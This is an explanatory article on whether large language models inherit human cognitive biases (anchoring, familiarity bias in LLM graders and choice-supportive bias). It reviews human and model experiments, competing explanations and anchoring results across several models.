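# Do language models inherit human cognitive biases? Anchoring, familiarity and choice-supportive bias

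## The three biases in people, and what inheritance would mean

A cognitive bias is a systematic shift in judgment caused by something that should not affect it. Psychologists have measured such shifts in people for more than half a century. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often show similar shifts in similar experiments. These models learn largely from text that people wrote, so one possible explanation is that they pick up human biases from that text. This claim, called inheritance, is hard to test.

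Anchoring is the pull of an estimate or score toward a number seen beforehand, called the anchor. Choice-supportive bias means judging an option more favourably, or holding to it more firmly, because one chose it. Familiarity bias is the tendency of a language model that grades text to rate predictable text higher than human raters' scores would justify. The closest human bias is the liking people develop for things they have met before.

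### Anchoring in people

In 1974 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an experiment in which they spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants to get a number between 0 and 100. They asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then asked the participants to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25% in groups that got a 10 and 45% in groups that got a 65, even though the wheel gave no information about the United Nations. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

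An anchor can also come from a person's own unfinished calculation. Tversky and Kahneman gave high school students five seconds to estimate a product. The median estimate was 2,250 among students who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and 512 among those who saw the same numbers in rising order. The correct answer is 40,320. Tversky and Kahneman thought the students multiplied the first few numbers and then adjusted the result upward, but not far enough.

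The effect has held up well since then, with some qualifications. The meta-analysis *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* pools 2,601 effect sizes and reports a large average effect of 0.825 standard deviations, which stays large after correcting for publication bias. But the effect shrinks or disappears when the anchor is a random number, like the one the wheel supplied. It also shrinks when people have an incentive to be accurate, contrary to the 1974 result. So if a language model ignores a random number, that doesn't show that it differs from people.

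Psychologists have not settled why people anchor. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start at the anchor and adjust away from it, but stop too soon. If so, people with less time should end up closer to the anchor. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, tested this prediction in four preregistered studies with 898 participants. In one study, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers after a hint that was either double or about half the true figure. Estimates averaged 1,567 km longer after the high hints than after the low ones, a very large anchoring effect, but a two-minute limit made no significant difference to it. The other three studies found no effect of time either. The test was imperfect because people under the limit did not report feeling more hurried than the others, although they answered the river questions in about half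 the time. Anchoring itself largely vanished in two of the studies, which replaced typed numbers with a visual scale or a choice between two answers.

The main alternative to the adjustment account is that an anchor brings to mind facts that agree with it. Röseler and colleagues think earlier experiments have already falsified this alternative. They still consider some version of adjustment the most promising explanation. Anchoring is a robust effect, but researchers have not yet agreed on its cause.

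### Mere exposure

The psychologist Robert Zajonc proposed that repeated exposure to something is enough to make people like it more. In *Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure*, Zajonc (1968) tested the idea on 72 people, using twelve invented seven-letter words that he passed off as Turkish. An experimenter showed each word on a card for about two seconds and pronounced it, and the participant repeated it. Some words appeared 25 times, others 10, 5, 2 or 1 times, and two never appeared. Zajonc rotated the words through these frequencies across groups of participants so that a pleasant-sounding word would not skew the results. Afterwards he told the participants that the words were adjectives and asked them to guess, on a seven-point scale, how good or bad each word's meaning was.

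All twelve words got better ratings from people who had encountered them at least five times than from people who had encountered them at most twice. By chance, that would happen about once in 4,000 tries. Practice in pronouncing the words might have explained the result, so Zajonc repeated the experiment with Chinese-like characters that participants only looked at. The effect appeared for every character but one. Later research found that liking rises with repetition only up to a point and then declines.

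Zajonc's findings on printed text bear on language models more directly than the card experiment does. He asked 100 students which word in each of 154 pairs of opposites had the more favourable meaning, then looked up how common the words were in print. In all but 28 pairs, the word the students preferred was also the more common one. "Good" occurred about five times as often as "bad" in the count he used. Zajonc argued that frequent use makes people see a word more favourably, but granted that people may also write more about what they like. Either way, favourable words tend to be more common in print, and a program that learns from printed text learns from that imbalance.

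### Choice-supportive memory

People tend to remember their past choices as better than they were. Mather, Shafir and Johnson (2000), in *Misremembrance of Options Past*, had students choose between two job candidates, two blind dates or two roommates. Each option had good and bad features; one roommate, for example, was good at resolving conflicts but often passed out drunk at parties. After five minutes or about 45 minutes of unrelated questionnaires, the students were given a shuffled list of the features with some new ones mixed in, and had to say from memory which option each feature had belonged to, or that it was new.

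The scoring deserves a closer look, because later experiments on models borrow from it. Call the options A and B. For each student, Mather and colleagues computed

The score is (share of good features credited to A + share of bad features credited to B) − (share of bad features credited to A + share of good features credited to B).

They then rescaled these values so that the average over all students in a scenario was zero, and reversed the sign for students who had chosen B. If choice and memory were unrelated, the final scores would average zero. Without the rescaling, a scenario where most students chose A and nearly everybody remembered A fondly would appear to show a choice-supportive bias even if the two were unrelated. The final scores averaged between 0.22 and 0.44 standard deviations in favour of the chosen option. Most of this came from the good features. Students more readily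 credited their choice with the other option's good features than they attributed their choice's bad features to the other option.

These scores don't show whether the bias comes from the act of choosing or from the later belief about what one chose. Henkel and Mather (2007), in *Memory attributions for choices*, tested this by misleading students about their choices. The students chose between pairs of options, such as cars, roommates or apartments, and came back a week later. The experimenters then reminded them which options they had picked, but gave false reminders for two of the four scenarios in the analysis. Among the 48 students who accepted the reminders, memory favoured whichever option they now believed they had chosen. The bias score was about the same after false reminders (0.50) as after true ones (0.47). The students also credited the supposed choice with good features that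 had never been in either description, which closer attention to the good points while choosing cannot explain.

This finding is convenient for work on language models, because an experimenter can write a false choice into a model's conversation as easily as Henkel and Mather circled the wrong roommate on a questionnaire. The human research also offers assigned options as a control. Lind, Visentini and colleagues (2017) reviewed the literature in *Choice-Supportive Misremembering* and found that memory does not favour an option that an experimenter assigned, unless people think the assignment was made in their best interest. They judged the evidence solid for one kind of error, crediting a real feature to the wrong option, and considerably weaker for others, such as remembering a distance as shorter than it was or selectively forgetting a fault.

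All these experiments measure memory. Studies of models more often measure how favourably a model rates an option after choosing it, or whether it sticks to that option when challenged. A further difficulty with these studies is that the choice may simply reflect a preference the model already had.

### How a language model is made

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. To produce text, the software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the sequence, and runs the model again on the longer sequence, repeating these steps until the text is finished.

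The probabilities depend on the model's weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, developers run an enormous amount of text through the model, including web pages, books, forum posts and computer code. At each position, the training procedure compares the model's probabilities with the actual next token and changes the weights slightly to make that token more probable. The procedure rewards accurate prediction, whether or not the text shows good judgment. The simplest argument for inheritance is that if the people who wrote the text were swayed by irrelevant numbers, and the text shows it, then a model that predicts the text well will reproduce that bias.

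Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Given a question, it may answer, or it may add more questions, as if continuing an exam paper. Post-training, which is all training after pretraining, turns the base model into an assistant. In instruction tuning, developers train the model on example requests paired with suitable answers. Training on human preferences usually follows. People compare two answers to the same request and mark the better one, and developers train a second model to predict these choices. They then adjust the language model toward answers that the second model scores highly. Developers now also train on judgments from other models, and on tasks such as mathematics where software can check the answer.

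Human judgment therefore enters a model's training in more than one way. For example, a model could acquire a preference for familiar phrasing from the choices of the people who compared answers, even if the pretraining text did not contribute to it.

### Context, and models as graders

A model's context is the text it receives as input when it answers, including the instructions, the question, any documents, and its own earlier replies. The model's weights ordinarily stay fixed during a conversation, so one reply can affect the next only through the context. For a model, an anchor is a number somewhere in that text.

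Experiments borrowed from psychology can mean something different for a language model, because its context takes the place of memory. Zhuang, Cao and colleagues (2025) pointed this out in *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators*, where they adapted Henkel and Mather's test for language models. A student who returns after a week has forgotten which car had the rust, but a model still has both descriptions in its context and could, in principle, copy the right answer. If it attributes the rust to the wrong car anyway, the cause is probably not a faded memory. Zhuang and colleagues therefore added a second test without recall, in which a model interprets neutral traits of the chosen and the rejected candidate.

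Much of the evidence on anchoring and familiarity comes from model graders, which are language models that score or compare texts (also called LLM judges, or LLM-as-a-judge). Graders are cheap and quick, and they don't need a reference answer. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara, 2024) uses a typical set-up. The model receives a news article, a summary of it and a definition of one quality, such as coherence, and must reply with a score from 1 to 10 followed by its reasons. The study compares these scores with expert ratings of the same summaries to measure how closely they agree.

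*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) lists commercial uses of LLM judges, including filtering content and deciding whether a draft needs another revision. In a revision loop, the first draft's score can remain in the context when the model grades the second. People who build such loops often assume that each verdict is independent of the one before, but the old score can serve as an anchor.

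### Perplexity

Familiarity bias needs a measure of how familiar a text is to a model, and researchers use perplexity. For a text of N tokens,

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log p(token | preceding tokens) ),

where p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually occurred, and the sum runs over all N tokens. Take a text of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. Their natural logarithms are about −0.69, −1.39 and −2.08, which add up to −4.16. Dividing by 3 and reversing the sign gives 1.39, and exp(1.39) is 4. The model was on average as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens at every step. A text that the model predicts with complete certainty has a perplexity of 1, the lowest possible value, and surprising text has a high one.

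Pretraining reduces the average inside the formula, so it lowers a model's perplexity on human text. Perplexity depends on both the text and the model, so the same legal contract may have low perplexity under one model and high perplexity under another.

Low perplexity and high ratings can go together without bias. A garbled summary has high perplexity, and any competent grader should mark it down. Stureborg and colleagues therefore compared the grader with human experts on the same summaries. They attributed familiarity bias to the grader because its scores followed perplexity more closely than the experts' did. They cite Zajonc for the idea, but the parallel is loose. Zajonc controlled how often each person encountered a word and held everything else constant. Perplexity is an existing property of a text and is bound up with its style, subject and quality. A sentence can also be highly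 predictable to a model even if it never appeared in the training data.

### Three claims that are easy to run together

The claim that language models "have human biases" may mean that models behave as people do, that they do so for the same reason, or that they do so because of the human text they were trained on. Only the third is inheritance, and the second and third can each be true without the other. A model might learn to give anchored answers by imitating text, with nothing inside it that works like human anchoring. Or a model and a person might share a mechanism because both face the same problem, such as how much weight to give a number that somebody has just mentioned, in which case the model's bias could have arisen without human text.

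Resemblance in behaviour is the easiest kind to establish. It takes an experiment with a control condition, in which the irrelevant number or the earlier choice is missing or different, and human results to compare with the model's. The model's answers should shift in the same direction as people's and by a comparable amount. For numerical estimates, researchers check the size of the shift with a measure called the anchoring index. The model should also show the same exceptions, so if people do not favour an option that somebody merely assigned to them, the model should not favour it either. The questions should be new, because the wheel of fortune experiment and its results of 25% and 45% appear in many textbooks and articles, and a model could repeat those numbers from its training text without being open to anchoring in general. Kapetanovic and colleagues write that models inherit societal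 biases from training data, but for cognitive biases they speak only of "functional analogs" of the human ones.

Showing that models and people have a bias for the same reason requires knowing the human reason, and nobody knows it for anchoring. Psychologists have explained mere exposure by the ease of processing what is familiar, or by a wariness of new things that wears off. High probability might count as a model's version of ease, but wariness has no obvious counterpart. Choice-supportive memory is better understood, since Henkel and Mather showed that people's belief at the moment of recall about which option they chose is enough to produce it. Mather and colleagues suggest that it may spare people regret, but saying the same of a language model would require a good deal of evidence. Models may also show a bias for a more mundane reason. Stureborg and colleagues call it unsurprising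 that when a model gives several scores in a row, one score influences the next, because the model computes each token from the tokens before it. Evidence about whether a reason is shared has to come from examining the model's internals, or from experiments that vary the conditions on which a proposed human mechanism depends.

Inheritance is a causal claim, so the best evidence for it would come from changing the pretraining text. Ideally, researchers would pretrain two models that differ only in whether their text contains the human pattern, and compare their biases. But nobody has a practical way to remove anchoring from web text at full scale. Researchers can instead compare a base model with its post-trained version, or give different models the same further training and see whether they end up with the same biases. A bias that is weak in the base model and strong after instruction tuning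 cannot come from the pretraining text alone.

A model can inherit a bias from people's writing only if the writing shows the bias in a form the model can learn. In anchoring experiments, participants see a number and then write down an estimate, but ordinary text often leaves out the number that influenced the writer. When both numbers do appear, as with an asking price and an offer, the first usually carries real information about the second. A preference for round numbers is easier to look for in text, because anyone can count how often they appear. Stureborg and colleagues found in 2024 that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 favoured scores such as 90 and 95 when grading summaries on a scale from 1 to 100. They assumed that this habit came from human text, but said that how the models acquired it from that text was an open question.

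## Four explanations and what each predicts

A language model could share a bias with people for at least four reasons. It could have learned the bias by imitating biased writing in its pretraining text. The bias could result from how language models process text, regardless of who wrote it. The apparent bias could be a sensible use of information in the prompt, which looks like an error only because the experimenter made that information useless. Or developers could have introduced the bias in post-training. Only the first explanation is inheritance, although several of the four could contribute to the same bias.

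### Imitation

On this explanation, a model given a problem in an experiment continues it as a biased writer would. Researchers often take this explanation for granted. *The Idola Tribus of AI* (2025), a study of models that find patterns in number series where none exist, calls human-like biases a "negative legacy inherited from human data". The only reason it gives is that models learn from human text.

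The best precedent is word embeddings, an older technique that represents each word as a list of numbers computed from the words that tend to appear near it. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) recounts that embeddings computed from large bodies of text reproduced people's implicit associations years before the public could use chatbots. Associations are easy to learn from text because they show directly in which words occur together, but anchoring is harder to learn because text often leaves out the anchor.

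Text can also describe a bias, as when an article reports that people behave in a certain way. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) tested how two 2024 models, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, respond to such reports. The prompts described two invented currencies, Tenits and Tanas, that exchange one for one. Some said that people preferred 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas, which suggests a liking for Tenits. Others said that people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas, which is uninformative, since 12 is more than 11. The models then chose between a sure payment in one currency and a lottery that paid 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas with equal chances. They favoured sure payments in the currency people had picked, about as strongly when the reported choices were uninformative as when they revealed a real preference. The effect weakened but persisted when the sure payment was worth only half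 as much as the lottery.

The same study looked at loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. Reports of a fictitious experiment in which people were loss averse made both models more loss averse, and it made no difference whether the experiment had 43 participants or 10,583. When given the abstract of a real meta-analysis that found strong loss aversion, GPT-4o weighted losses 1.79 times as heavily as gains, compared with 1.04 times when given a real abstract that found almost none. The difference was much smaller for Qwen, which gave losses 1.17 and 1.05 times the weight of gains.

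Yechiam and Tarabeih varied the prompt and not the training data, so their experiments don't directly test their conclusion that scientific papers on biases can become self-fulfilling prophecies for language models. The prompts with abstracts included an instruction to answer using only the information provided, so following the abstract was close to following instructions. The imitation account also doesn't easily explain the control condition, which had no abstract. In that condition, GPT-4o weighted losses only 1.09 times as heavily as gains, and Qwen leaned slightly toward gains. Both models had presumably trained on a lot of writing about loss aversion, so if reports in the training text worked like reports in the prompt, both should have been clearly loss averse even without an abstract.

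### The way models process text

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that pass text through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention gives each token a weighted average of information from itself and the tokens before it. A rule called the causal mask sets the weight on all later tokens to zero. A number near the start of a prompt can therefore affect everything after it, even if the number is irrelevant.

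Models also continue patterns they find in a prompt. *CBEval* (2024) attributes anchoring to this ability, since a model given several high numbers is likely to produce another. A model can learn to do this from ordinary text, where nearby numbers tend to be similar, without seeing any examples of human anchoring.

Wu, Guo and Yiu (2026), in *Bias by Necessity*, make a much stronger claim. They say that anchoring, order effects and primacy (extra influence for whatever comes first) are mathematically unavoidable in models of this kind. They make three assumptions:

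- attention weights are never negative, and at least one token gives some weight to an earlier one;
- the causal mask applies in every layer;
- the output depends on both the content and the position of tokens.

Their central quantity is the positional privilege of a position j, the total attention it receives. For a text of n tokens,

Φ(j) = Σ over layers Σ from i = j to n of E[A(i, j)],

where A(i, j) is the weight that token i gives to token j, and E is the average. They argue that privilege always falls from the start of a text to the end, because more tokens can attend to an early position than to a late one.

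The proof has a gap because it works only if the tokens after two positions attend to both equally, which is not among the assumptions. For example, in a one-layer model with three tokens, tokens 2 and 3 could both put almost all their weight on token 2. Token 1 can attend only to itself, so it would receive a total weight of about 1 while token 2 would receive about 2, giving the later position more privilege.

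The total attention a token receives is also a poor measure of its influence on the answer. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) analyses a simplified transformer in which every token attends equally to itself and all earlier tokens. With one layer, each part of the prompt has the same influence on the final position, even though early tokens receive more attention in total. Early tokens gain an advantage from the second layer onwards, because they can then also influence the final position through the tokens in between. With two layers, the influence of a token a fraction x of the way through the prompt is ln(1/x), which is 2.3 at the 10% mark, 0.69 halfway and 0.11 at the 90% mark. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) proves that causal masking favours early tokens more strongly as layers are added.

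Real transformers also have residual connections, which carry each token's own representation forward past every layer and counteract the bias toward early tokens. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) proves that stronger residual connections shift influence toward recent tokens. Whether the first or the last number in a prompt has more effect thus depends on the balance between these opposing effects and on what the model learned in training.

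The theorems prove less than Wu and colleagues say. Their theorem on primacy shows only that order matters for some input. Any model that can distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog" meets that condition, and so would a model that always favoured the end of a list. Wu and colleagues also come close to assuming their result when they assume that output depends on position.

The anchoring theorem states that when an anchor comes before a question, the answer must share information with the anchor. The reasoning is that attention adds some signal from the anchor to the model's internal representation at the question. But the rest of the network can cancel that signal before it reaches the answer. Even if the signal gets through, the theorem doesn't predict which way it moves the estimate, so a model whose estimates moved away from every anchor would also satisfy it. The formula's minimum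 for the shared information is also too high for most anchoring experiments. For a typical model with 32 layers, average attention of 0.05 and an entropy of 2 nats (a unit of information), the minimum is 32 × 0.05 × 2 = 3.2 nats. The experiments usually use one high and one low anchor, and a number with two possible values carries at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats. Wu and colleagues call their figure an order-of-magnitude estimate, but even with 0.69 in place of 2, the formula gives a minimum of 1.1 nats, which is more than the anchor contains.

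Their last theorem concerns how much computation it takes to remove order effects by averaging a model's output over every ordering of the input. Ten items have 3,628,800 orderings, but by the theorem's formula, a random sample of 2,500 brings the expected error down to 0.01 in the worst case. The theorem doesn't cover other remedies, such as scoring each of ten summaries in a separate conversation. It also has little bearing on anchoring, because shuffling the prompt doesn't remove the anchor.

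Wu and colleagues also tested 12 models from 2024 or earlier, including GPT-4 and Claude 3. Each model received 200 anchoring trials, with the anchor placed in one of eight sentences. An exponential decline in the anchor's pull from the first sentence to the last explained 89% of the variance, compared with 74% for a straight line. Position evidently mattered in these models. But the team found that people also anchor more when the number comes before the background information than after it, so imitation would predict the same pattern.

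They report an effect of 0.52 standard deviations in 289 human participants and present it as a success for the theory, which predicted 0.35 to 0.55. But the means and standard deviations they give imply an effect of about 0.79, which is outside that range. The predicted range also comes mostly from a scaling constant calibrated on earlier human experiments. The decline measured in the language models enters the prediction as a factor of about 0.05.

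A weaker claim still holds. Nothing in a transformer's design prevents an irrelevant number from affecting the answer, so a model has to learn to ignore it.

The training objective offers a similar explanation for familiarity bias, since pretraining rewards a model for assigning high probability to the kinds of text it trains on. But assigning high probability to a text doesn't by itself lead a model to grade it highly. The grade depends on how probable a token such as "9" is after the text, and a model can assign high probability to a dull summary and still give "4" a higher probability than "9". The explanation also needs a link between predictable text and praise. One possible link is that people praise conventional writing more often, but then the explanation depends on human judgment again.

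### Reasonable inference

One prompt in *CBEval* asks for the number of jellybeans in a hidden jar and adds that a friend guesses 750. *CBEval* counts moving toward 750 as anchoring, but a friend's guess is evidence, and someone with no better information should use it.

How far to move depends on how reliable the hint is. Suppose that a model's own knowledge puts a quantity at 50, with a standard deviation of 20, and that the prompt mentions 90. If the model treats 90 as a hint with a standard deviation of 40, and both uncertainties follow a normal distribution, Bayes' rule weights each number by one over its squared standard deviation:

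weight on the anchor = (1/40²) / (1/20² + 1/40²) = 0.000625 / 0.003125 = 0.2

estimate = 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 90 = 58

A hint of 10 would give 42. The anchoring index is the distance between the two estimates divided by the distance between the two anchors, which here is 16/80, or 0.2. An experimenter would record an anchoring effect even though the model had made no mistake. An index of 0.5 would require a hint as reliable as the model's own knowledge. Turner and Schley (2016) built a similar Bayesian tool, the Anchor Integration Model, to measure anchoring in people. It does not address whether the effect is rational.

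The calculation also predicts that a model will resist anchors more when it is more confident, whether or not that confidence is justified. If the standard deviation of the model's own knowledge were 5 instead of 20, the anchor's weight would fall to about 0.015 and the estimate to 50.6. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) describes earlier experiments that found this pattern. Models resisted anchors when they were confidently wrong and shifted toward them when they were unsure, even if accurate. This is consistent with reasonable inference but doesn't establish it, because almost any influence will move a weakly held answer more than a firm one.

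Now suppose the prompt says that a wheel of fortune produced the 90. The number carries no information about the quantity, so its weight should be zero and the estimate should be 50. Any remaining pull is an error unless it comes from the way the question is asked. When somebody asks whether a quantity is above or below 90, one can fairly assume that the answer isn't obvious and that 90 is therefore at least plausible. Experimenters can test whether this assumption explains the pull by leaving out the comparison and mentioning the number as an unrelated detail.

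People behave partly as this account predicts. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* found weaker or no effects for random numbers and for numbers that people merely come across. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, a preregistered experiment with 1,968 people, found that anchors had less effect when they were less informative about the answer, and that people who felt they knew more about the subject anchored less.

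Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues (2017) defend anchoring as rational in a different sense. They argue that it can result from a sensible limit on thinking time, even if the anchor is worthless as evidence. On their account, a person starts from the anchor and considers a series of small changes, keeping those that make the estimate more plausible and occasionally one that doesn't. After enough steps the starting point no longer matters, but every step takes time and improves the estimate less than the one before. Suppose the anchor is 90, the person's knowledge points to 50, and each step removes a fifth of the remaining gap on average. The first five steps lower the estimate by about 27, the next five by 9 and the five after that by 3. Somebody whose time has value will stop before reaching 50, so the estimate will still lean toward the anchor.

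In two experiments, Lieder and colleagues found that people adjusted less when time was costly and more when errors were costly, whether they were given the anchor or came up with it themselves. Röseler and colleagues, who found no effect of time limits on anchoring in their own work, object that these tasks were very different from ordinary anchoring experiments. The metastudy's results are mixed. Anchoring grew stronger when people had to keep something else in mind, as the theory predicts, but incentives made little or no difference.

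The effort of thinking may not limit a language model as it limits a person. A standard transformer does much the same computation for each token and cannot stop early to save time. A model that writes out its reasoning before answering is more like a person in this respect, because it can take more steps or fewer. If it starts from the anchor and adjusts, longer reasoning should reduce the anchor's effect.

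A model's own earlier answer can also be evidence. It may record the result of a calculation that the model would otherwise have to repeat, and because software picks tokens partly at random, the average of two answers is usually more accurate than a single answer. But the earlier answer mostly draws on information the model still has, so treating it as independent support would count that information twice. Another source of equal quality deserves more weight because it may add new information. It is harder to justify, on this reasoning, treating an option as better merely because the model chose it, at least when all the facts are still in the context.

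### Post-training

Developers could also unintentionally create these biases after pretraining. Raters who compare answers may prefer the one closer to a figure they mentioned in their request, and training would then push the model toward the user's number. In an experiment, this deference would look like anchoring. Raters may also mark down an assistant that contradicts itself, which would teach the model to stand by its earlier answers, even bad ones. Instruction tuning could add to the problem if the example requests seldom contain irrelevant details, because the model would then learn to treat every detail as relevant.

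*Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* argues that training a model to match human preferences may itself spread bias. It adds that this training reduces overt biases but seems to leave covert ones untouched. Other kinds of training may reduce bias. For example, training on mathematics with checked answers rewards a model for ignoring irrelevant numbers and correcting its own mistakes. This explanation therefore predicts that biases will vary with the developer and the training method.

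*Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* also cites evidence that anchoring depends on post-training. This evidence doesn't show where the bias began, because post-training might create a bias or bring out one that was already there. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) addresses this with cross-tuning, which finetunes different pretrained models on the same instruction data.

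### Where the predictions differ

Comparisons between base and tuned models need care because a base model's erratic answers can hide a bias. Experiments on a model's earlier answers have to separate the effect of an answer's content from the effect of its label, for instance by attributing the same answer to somebody else. Testing many biases at once is useful because imitation predicts the direction of each one. If a model errs in the opposite direction from people, imitation is a hard explanation to defend, unless the training text warns against the human error so often that the model overcorrects.

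| Comparison | Imitation | The way models process text | Reasonable inference | Post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base or tuned model | The base model already has the bias | Both have it, since the architecture is the same | Both may have it; more capable models should be better at telling useful numbers from useless ones | Weak or absent in the base model, stronger after tuning, and different between developers |
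| Random or informative anchor | As in people: weaker for random numbers, sometimes absent | Even a random number has some pull unless the model has learned to ignore it | No pull from a plainly random number as evidence; some if the model starts from it and adjusts too little | Most pull from numbers that the user seems to endorse |
| Own or another's answer | The model favours its own, as people do with their choices | Little difference if wording and position are the same | Another's answer counts for more if the source is equally good | Deference favours the user's answer, consistency the model's own |
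| All human biases or only some | Those that show in text, in the human direction | Those that involve order, repetition or predictability, including some that people lack | Those that are sensible habits outside the laboratory | Those that training happened to reward, possibly reversed |

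## Experiments on anchoring in numerical estimates

In most anchoring experiments on language models, researchers ask the same question with a low anchor, with a high anchor and with no anchor. Since a model's answers vary from run to run, they ask each version many times, often 30 or 100, and compare the sets of answers. The repeated runs take the place of the participants in a human study, although they all come from one model.

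The usual measure is the anchoring index, the gap between the two estimates divided by the gap between the two anchors. The psychologists Karen Jacowitz and Daniel Kahneman introduced it in 1995, using median estimates. The index is 0 if the anchors made no difference and 1 if everyone repeated the anchor they were given. For the wheel of fortune experiment it is (45 − 25) / (65 − 10) = 0.36, so people's estimates moved a little over a third as far as the anchors did. Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, put the usual human result at 0.4 to 0.6.

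The index doesn't account for the correct answer or for whether the anchor is a good hint or a useless number, so the kind of anchor an experiment uses matters a great deal.

### Anchors that carry information

Lou and Sun (2024), in *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4o on 62 questions from a game in which players predict everyday events. Taha Yasseri and Jannie Reher had already used the questions to study anchoring in people. Every version of a question gave a reference figure, and the anchored versions added a hint. One question asked for the temperature in Ottawa on Sunday at 1 p.m. The reference figure was last Sunday's 68°F, and the hint was a prediction of 60°F from "Tom" or 76°F from "Sally". Lou and Sun call such predictions expert hints. Other questions used facts as anchors, such as a share's lowest or highest price on a day the week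 before.

Predictions moved the answers much further than facts did. On the 12 questions with predictions, Lou and Sun's figures imply that GPT-4's average answer shifted by 0.88 of the distance between the anchors, and GPT-4o's by 0.78. On the 42 questions with factual anchors, GPT-4's shifted by only about 0.25. For two of the predictions, each model's answers under the high and low anchors differed by exactly the distance between the anchors, which suggests that the models just repeated the prediction. Over the whole set, GPT-4's average index was about 0.45, compared with 0.61 for people, who also followed predictions more than facts.

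This is hard to call an error, since a model can't look up next Sunday's temperature and an expert's prediction is evidence. Lou and Sun compared the answers with one another, not with what happened, so their results don't show whether the hints made the answers worse.

They also report that anchoring was not significant with irrelevant hints, but in the eight questions concerned, the irrelevant number was the reference figure, not the anchor. In one, the models had to estimate how many upvotes a post on a Reddit forum would get, and were given the forum's number of subscribers for reference. The anchors were the lowest and highest numbers of upvotes among the last ten posts, which are clearly relevant. The models' answers to these eight questions varied too much to show a consistent effect. None of the 62 questions used a random anchor.

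In bargaining, the seller's opening price is the anchor. Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, had pairs of models negotiate over 161 items from a set of Craigslist listings, twice for each item. In one condition the prompt told the seller to open above its target price. In another the seller had no such instruction, and in a third the prompt also warned the buyer about the tactic. To compare a stool with an apartment, they converted each price into a utility for the buyer:

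buyer's utility = (highest acceptable price − price paid) / (highest acceptable price − buyer's target price).

The buyer's highest acceptable price was 30% of the way down from the seller's target to the buyer's. For one apartment, the targets were $2,550 and $1,530, so the buyer's limit was $2,244. When a GPT-4o seller opened at $2,550, it and a GPT-4o buyer settled at $2,150, which gave the buyer a utility of 94/714, or 0.13. When the seller opened at $2,750, they settled at $2,450, and the buyer's utility fell to −0.29.

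Takenami and colleagues paired each of four models from 2024 with itself, and the same thing happened with all four. The instruction to open high reduced the average buyer's utility from −0.04 to −0.41 for GPT-4o, from 0.20 to −0.34 for GPT-4, from 0.42 to −0.21 for Llama 3 70B and from 0.02 to −0.39 for Qwen2.5-32B. GPT-4o buyers often reported more satisfaction after paying more, apparently because they had talked the seller down from a higher price. People's satisfaction also doesn't always match what they gain.

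Some of this effect may not be anchoring. Buyers can infer something about what the seller will accept from the asking price, and a seller prompted to open high may also bargain harder afterwards. If the two sides in the apartment example had met halfway between the opening price and the buyer's target, the higher opening would have added $100 to the final price, but it added $300. The experiment doesn't show how much of the difference came from the opening price itself and how much from the seller's later behaviour.

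### Anchors that carry none

Huang and colleagues built a set of questions called SynAnchors to test two kinds of anchoring. In the 60 semantic questions, the model first has to judge whether a quantity is higher or lower than an anchor and then estimate it, for example whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords, and then how many it has. In the 40 numerical questions, an unrelated sentence such as "The slot machine stopped on 114" comes before a question such as how many kilograms a pelican weighs. The model isn't asked to compare the weight with 114, so nothing implies that 114 is a plausible answer.

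They asked each version 100 times. A semantic question counted as anchored if the high and low anchors produced significantly different answers and the index was above 0.4. A numerical question counted as anchored if it showed a significant difference and a relative error above 0.2, where the relative error is the average of |answer with anchor − answer without| / |answer without|.

| Model | Average index, semantic questions | Semantic questions anchored | Numerical questions anchored |
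|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 0.50 | 50% | 61% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.62 | 48% | 68% |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 0.59 | 59% | 37% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.46 | 43% | 35% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 0.61 | 63% | 34% |
| Falcon3-7B-Instruct | 0.39 | 39% | 45% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.39 | 38% | 29% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.48 | 48% | 20% |
| GPT-4o | 0.34 | 37% | 13% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B, thinking mode | 0.32 | 33% | 5% |
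| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.28 | 32% | 15% |

These models date from 2024 and 2025. Two had an average index above the human range, four within it and five below it. The more capable models mostly ignored the slot machine but still followed many anchors that came with a comparison. This is roughly what one would expect if they treated the comparison as a hint, although the two sets use different questions and criteria.

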